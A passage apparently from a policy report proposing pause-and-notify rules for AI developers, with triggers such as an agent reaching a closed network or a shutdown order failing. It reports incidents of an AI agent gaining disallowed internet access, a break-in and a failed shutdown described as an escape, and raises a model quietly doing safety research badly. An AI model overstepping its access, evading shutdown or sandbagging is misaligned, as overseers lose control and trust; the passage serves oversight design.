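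A rule could avoid some of this by testing specific controls instead of the overall risk. These triggers have fairly definite answers:

- An agent reaches a network that the developer had closed to it.
- A shutdown order fails, or takes longer than a fixed limit.
- Monitoring doesn't cover a run that the developer's own safety case says it covers.
- Staff don't establish within a set time that a severe alert is false.

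A rule could require the developer to pause the affected run and notify an outside supervisor after a first breach, and to pause all similar work after a repeated one until the supervisor had inspected the repair. OpenAI's staff saw disallowed internet access around 26 May, about six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in began. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to pause the affected run then, if somebody had reported the access. The failed shutdown in September would also have triggered the rule, although OpenAI paused work after that escape without one.

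Reporting would remain the weak point. A developer that searched its records thoroughly would trigger more pauses than one that didn't look, so the supervisor would need to treat missing logs and unmonitored runs as breaches too. Embedded evaluators could check for these if they could read the relevant records and speak freely to staff. They would also need a duty, absent from the present agreements, to report breaches to someone who could impose the pause.

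Triggers of this kind would still miss a model that followed every network rule and shutdown order but did its safety research slightly badly.
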